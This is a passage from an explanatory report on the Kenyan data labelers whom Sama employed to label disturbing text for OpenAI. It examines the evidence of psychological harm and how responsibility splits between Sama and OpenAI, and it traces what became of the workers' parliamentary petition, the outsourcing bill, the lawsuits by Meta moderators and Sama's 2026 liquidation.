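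Sama also told The Wall Street Journal that its leadership had not known about the project's psychological effects. This could be true, since problems seem to have been poorly communicated inside the company, but it isn't much of a defense. Mathenge told Rowe that he had tried to tell the wellness department about his team's condition and found it "very non-committal". Cant and colleagues described a "culture of fear" at Sama in which workers often kept problems from managers. Senior executives told the same researchers they had not known how widely the company used one-month contracts.

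### The evidence of psychological harm

The labelers' testimony is good evidence of what they felt and when, though those who suffered most may have been the most likely to speak. It can't establish a diagnosis, or separate the effects of the text they labeled from those of low pay, insecure contracts and the pandemic.

Research on Sama's other staff shows why that last problem is serious. Cant and colleagues conducted 46 interviews, mostly after Sama had stopped moderating content. Workers described in detail the depression, burnout and exhaustion they felt while trying to meet deadlines and targets. The researchers also identified secondary traumatic stress, a reaction to repeated exposure to other people's trauma, as a major concern. Two years later, Fairwork interviewed 32 workers, some of whom described constant monitoring, fear of dismissal and periods without pay between contracts.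 These workers mainly labeled images for clients such as carmakers and retailers. If that work was already a strain, some of the distress among those who labeled OpenAI's text may have come from the way Sama ran its offices, which would reduce the text's role but hardly help Sama's defense.

Kenyan moderators are a closer comparison in terms of the content they reviewed. About 200 workers are suing Sama and Meta, and one of them, Nathan Nkunzimana, said in CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* that a psychiatric evaluation had found them all to be ill. A worker who appeared in the same program wrote for Bot Populi that their team had been diagnosed with PTSD after reviewing footage of abuse and self-harm. These reports describe illness rather than general unhappiness, and they support the view that such work can make people ill. But the moderators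 watched images and video, and people suing an employer are not a random sample, so these reports can't be used to estimate the rate of illness among people who read text for five months.

A study could answer the question by assessing as many of the former labelers as possible, including those who never joined the campaign, and comparing them with Sama colleagues who labeled street scenes at the same time. Both groups would have worked for the same managers on similar contracts, so a large difference would suggest that the text caused the symptoms. Medical records from before the project would also help. An assessment now would come more than four years late, and people who have recovered might show no symptoms.

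### Who should answer for the conditions

The case for holding Sama responsible is that it employed the labelers, had a duty to provide them with a safe workplace, and could see them every day. It could also refuse work, as it did when it ended the image pilot. In 2022 it set up an "ethics guild" to review new projects, which has led it to turn some down, according to Cant and colleagues. And if the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid was enough for better wages, the price did not force Sama to pay the labelers so little.

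The argument for holding the client responsible starts with its power over the work. Naftali Wambalo, one of the workers suing Sama and Meta, told CBS News that technology companies should know how the jobs affect people because "they are the ones providing the work". Margarida Silva, who wrote a March 2026 report on data work for the Dutch research center SOMO, told Arends (2026), in *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, that big technology companies create both the need for this work and its conditions, and could use that power to improve those conditions. Her report found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. If only the intermediary is answerable, a client can benefit from bad conditions without having to find out about them.

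But clients differ in how much they control. A former Sama worker told Arends that Meta's own software tracked her productivity and even her bathroom breaks. There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI supervised the labelers' working day, and it said that it set no targets. OpenAI is most clearly responsible for the hazard itself. Its researchers reviewed the passages before sending them, so they knew what the labelers would read, and OpenAI could have required warnings, limits on exposure and proof of counseling before sending the first batch. It says it believed that most of these protections were in place. If its contracts with Sama required them, then Sama broke the contracts and OpenAI failed to check, but if there was only an understanding, OpenAI sent dangerous material to workers without making sure they would be protected.

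Sama was responsible for pay and daily treatment, but OpenAI was still responsible for the text it sent. Kenyan courts have been considering, in the cases against Meta, how far a client can be liable, but companies that buy data labeling can act without a ruling. Fairwork now encourages them to write labor standards into supplier agreements and offers follow-up audits after one or two years. Such an audit would have come too late for a five-month project, so short contracts for hazardous work need checks before the work begins.

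## What happened to the petition and its demands

The petition probably never reached the floor of the National Assembly. There is no sign that a committee studied it or that parliament has passed the law the workers wanted. Some of their demands came up again in a bill and in lawsuits by other Sama workers, but often in a form the petitioners had not asked for. By November 2026, Sama was going out of business.

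### How a petition moves through parliament

The National Council for Law Reporting's *Petition to Parliament (Procedure) Act* (2012) sets out the first steps. Petitioners submit a petition to the Clerk, who runs the Assembly's administration, or find a member to present it with the Speaker's consent. The Clerk has seven days to check that it follows the rules. It must be in English or Kiswahili, use temperate language, have no documents attached and explain what the petitioners have already done to get the matter addressed. If it falls short, the Clerk can tell them how to amend it. If it complies, it goes to the Speaker. The Speaker must report to the House any petition that a member does not present, according to a Speaker's statement on the website of Mzalendo (2023), a Kenyan group that monitors parliament.

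Petitioners must also state whether the same issues are before a court. The Act does not expressly allow the Clerk to refuse a petition for that reason, but its model form only has wording to confirm that there is no such case. The Speaker seems to require that there be none. In the debates that Mzalendo publishes, he sent a petition for a robotics and AI society to the Public Petitions Committee only after establishing that the matter was within the House's authority and not pending in court. Mzalendo's *Petitions to Parliament (Procedure)(Amendment) Bill, 2022* (2022) proposes letting a committee reject petitions on matters already in court. This suggests that its drafters thought the Act gave no clear power to do so.

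The Public Petitions Committee handles most petitions and normally has about three months to report. It tables its report in the House and sends it to the petitioners, and often nothing more happens. If the House does debate and adopt the report, Kenya's *National Assembly Bilingual Standing Orders* (2025) give the responsible Cabinet Secretary 60 days to report back to the relevant committee.

Under the same rules, a committee can fine a witness who ignores a summons up to 500,000 shillings or order their arrest. A committee could have used these powers to make Sama's managers in Nairobi testify, whereas journalists and Fairwork's researchers depended on what Sama chose to tell them about pay, warnings and counseling.

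### The search for the petition

The National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2026* lists 114 petitions that reached the House between November 2022 and 11 June 2026. None came from the Sama workers, and none concerns OpenAI or data labeling. The tracker's 20 August 2026 edition adds four petitions, about motorcycle loans, vervet monkeys, vets' pay and SIM cards.

The workers' petition is not among the 87 in the Senate of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker* (2026) either. It could have appeared there because a Clerk who receives a petition meant for the other house must forward it. Mzalendo's *Public Petitions*, a separate list, has no matching petition between April and August 2023.

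The Assembly's tracker still lists two other petitions that members withdrew in 2025, so withdrawal after presentation is unlikely to explain why the Sama workers' petition is missing from it. If the workers gave up on their petition, they probably did so before it reached the House.

The Assembly numbered its 2023 petitions up to 82, but 29 of those numbers are missing from the tracker. The numbers don't follow the order of presentation. Petition 15, for example, reached the House on 6 July, a week after petition 36. The Assembly therefore probably assigns numbers at an earlier stage, and some of the missing ones may belong to petitions that stalled. The workers' petition, filed on 11 July, could be one of these, since numbers 37, 38 and 39 are all missing, just before a petition that the Speaker conveyed in mid-August. This is weak evidence, because the gaps may have a more ordinary explanation,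 such as duplicates or clerical errors.

If the petition was refused, pending litigation may have been a reason. When the four men filed, Sama already faced lawsuits in Nairobi from Daniel Motaung and from a large group of Facebook moderators. Because the petition covered more than the OpenAI project, a cautious official could have decided that a court was already considering the same issues. But the lawsuits did not concern that project, and the petitioners could have narrowed their request. It is also possible that the Clerk asked for changes that nobody made.

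The subject itself was not an obstacle, since the House accepted other petitions about working conditions and technology. The tracker gives these dates:

| Petition | Reached the House | Committee report | Vote by the House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban TikTok | 15 August 2023 | 25 September 2024 | Adopted 18 February 2026 |
| Create a robotics and AI society | 30 November 2023 | 3 December 2025 | None listed |
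| Unfair dismissal at a flower farm | 5 December 2023 | 23 April 2025 | None listed |
| Protect motorcycle riders who work through apps | 18 September 2024 | 20 February 2025 | Adopted 2 April 2025 |
| Unfair labor practices at a sugar company | 8 April 2025 | Pending in June 2026 | None listed |

The closest comparison in time is a petition to ban TikTok by Bob Ndolo, the head of a consultancy, which the Speaker conveyed five weeks after the Sama workers filed theirs. The committee's report was due in November 2023 but came ten months late, and the House took almost 17 more months to adopt it. On that schedule, the labelers would have waited until late 2024 for findings about a project that ended in March 2022. Even a vote in their favor would not have changed the Employment Act, because that requires a bill.

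Parliament moved faster on the motorcycle riders' petition, which also sought legal recognition and protection for a new kind of work. The House adopted the report on that petition in less than seven months. It went to the committee on transport rather than the Public Petitions Committee, which may have helped.

The petitioners and their lawyers do not seem to have explained publicly what happened to the petition. The best place to look is probably the Clerk's register. The 2012 Act requires the register to record all petitions, and anyone may consult it during working hours.

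### The outsourcing bill

The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024, which started in the Senate, is the closest parliament has come to the law the workers asked for. A different act with the same name, which the president signed on 11 December 2024, changed laws on banking, standards and special economic zones, according to EY's *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025).

The government argues that the outsourcing bill would recognize remote and outsourced workers as employees. The Africa.com article *New Kenyan Law Targets Exploitation in Outsourcing Firms* presents the bill as a response to the Sama moderators' complaints. According to the article, the bill makes outsourcing firms responsible for their employees' welfare, requires them to supply the tools for the job and removes some ways of avoiding liability. Critics mentioned in the article fear that the extra risk and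 cost would drive outsourcing companies away.

Worker groups object that the bill would shield the foreign client from lawsuits. In September 2025, 35 tech workers, including content moderators and people who work through ride-hailing apps, asked the High Court to stop the National Assembly from considering it. They argued that the Senate had held no public participation sessions and had favored technology companies, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reported. The workers said the president had announced in December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. They also said the majority leader had confirmed that technology companies were threatening to withdraw their investments from Kenya unless the bill passed. The Oversight Lab, which campaigns against the exploitation of workers by big technology companies, supported the case.

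Both descriptions of the bill could be accurate. Making the outsourcing firm fully liable shows workers clearly whom to bring a claim against, but if only that firm is liable, workers can't hold its client responsible. The bill would then leave out much of what the labelers wanted to fix. The accounts of the bill also don't mention a rule on exposure to harmful content, which the petition had asked for.

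The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024 had its third reading on 7 August 2025, and Mzalendo's page on the bill shows no presidential assent. It is unclear whether the High Court granted the order.

A separate 2025 bill would amend the Companies Act to confirm that foreign companies not registered in Kenya can sue and be sued there, a point on which courts had given contradictory rulings, The Star (2025) reported. This could make it easier to sue a client like OpenAI in Kenya, but it would not make the client liable. If both bills became law and the critics are right about the first, a labeler could sue a foreign client and still lose because the law held only the outsourcing firm responsible.

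### The moderators' lawsuits

Kenyan courts have gone further than parliament on whether a foreign client can be held responsible for outsourced work. Their rulings all come from cases about Facebook moderation, not the labeling for OpenAI. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026) gives the clearest chronology.

Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. Meta replied that it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland, so a Kenyan court had no jurisdiction over it. In February 2023, Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case, partly because the company offered its products to Kenyans and earned advertising revenue from their use. Meta challenged the ruling, and the judge did not let Motaung serve the court papers on the company abroad until January 2024.

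The larger case began in March 2023, when 183 moderators sued over the end of Sama's Facebook contract. They said their dismissal was unfair and that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. A judge described Meta as their "true employer", in part because they had reviewed posts with Facebook's own software. In June 2023 the court issued interim orders requiring Sama to keep paying the moderators and Meta to provide them with medical and psychological care.

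After those orders, Meta agreed in August 2023 to mediation, with a former chief justice as the likely mediator and 21 days to reach a settlement. The mediation failed, and Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, accused the companies of "buying time". In December 2023 the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempt to block the claims, so both cases could go to trial. Nothias described the cases as still ongoing in 2026, roughly four years after Motaung filed.

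These rulings settle where the moderators can sue, but not whether Meta owes them anything. They would also be less useful to the OpenAI labelers, because Meta had millions of Kenyan users and managed the moderators' working day through its software. When Sama labeled text for OpenAI, ChatGPT did not yet exist, and OpenAI does not seem to have managed the work so closely. The labelers' lawyers would probably have to base their case on the fact that OpenAI chose the text.

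More former workers have come forward. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reported on another case against Meta and Sama, with claims averaging 120 million shillings a person. Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, counted more than 100 former workers seeking accountability for their conditions. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reported that the dispute with Meta was still going on in mid-November 2026.

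### Sama's layoffs and liquidation

Sama left content moderation in 2023 but still depended heavily on Meta. In April 2026 it announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a contract. Sama said it had tried to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The planned cuts were several times larger than those Sama made when it stopped moderating Facebook.

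Seven months later, on 9 November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on a letter telling creditors that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. The lawsuits may well have contributed, since they cost money to defend and can put off clients. But a company writing to its creditors has reason to blame somebody else, and the loss of the Meta contract looks at least as important. Only Sama's accounts could show how much each mattered.

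The liquidation makes people with claims against Sama less likely to be paid. A liquidator normally sells what a company owns and pays its creditors in an order set by law. Lenders with security over the assets are usually among the first paid, and employees often get some priority for recent unpaid wages. Damages for psychological injury usually rank lower, with ordinary debts. The moderators have not yet won their cases, so they would first have to prove that Sama owes them anything, and in many legal systems they would need permission to continue suing a company in liquidation. Much also depends on whether the assets belong to the Kenyan subsidiary that employed them or to its American parent.

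The rulings against Meta matter more now than when the courts made them, because if Sama cannot pay, Meta may be the only defendant that can. That risk also strengthens the case against any law that would hold only the outsourcing firm liable, since such a firm can go out of business while its clients remain rich.

The four petitioners are in a weaker position than the moderators. They do not appear to have sued anyone, and a petition to parliament does not make them creditors. Any labeler with unpaid wages might still be able to file a claim, if it is not too late. The investigation the petitioners asked for would also be harder now. Sama's managers will move on to other jobs, and a liquidator will hold the records that could settle the factual disputes, with little reason to keep them longer than the law requires.

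### Organizing and supplier standards

The labelers did gain organizations of their own. Okinyi and Mathenge went on to help lead Techworker Community Africa, a non-profit for technology workers. In early 2025, other Kenyan workers formed the Data Labelers Association. The association can concentrate on labelers' problems, such as unpredictable tasks and unpaid time, whereas the 2023 union campaign grew mainly out of the moderators' disputes.

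AI companies have mostly responded with standards they write themselves, like those OpenAI cited in its reply to the petition. Anthropic said in its 2025 system card for Claude 4 that it works only with data platforms committed to fair pay and safe workplaces, and that its contracts with them include wellness standards for crowd workers.

When such standards are in a contract, the client can enforce them, but the labelers usually can't, because they aren't party to the contract and may never see it. The petitioners wanted protections in Kenyan law, which a worker could use without the client's help.
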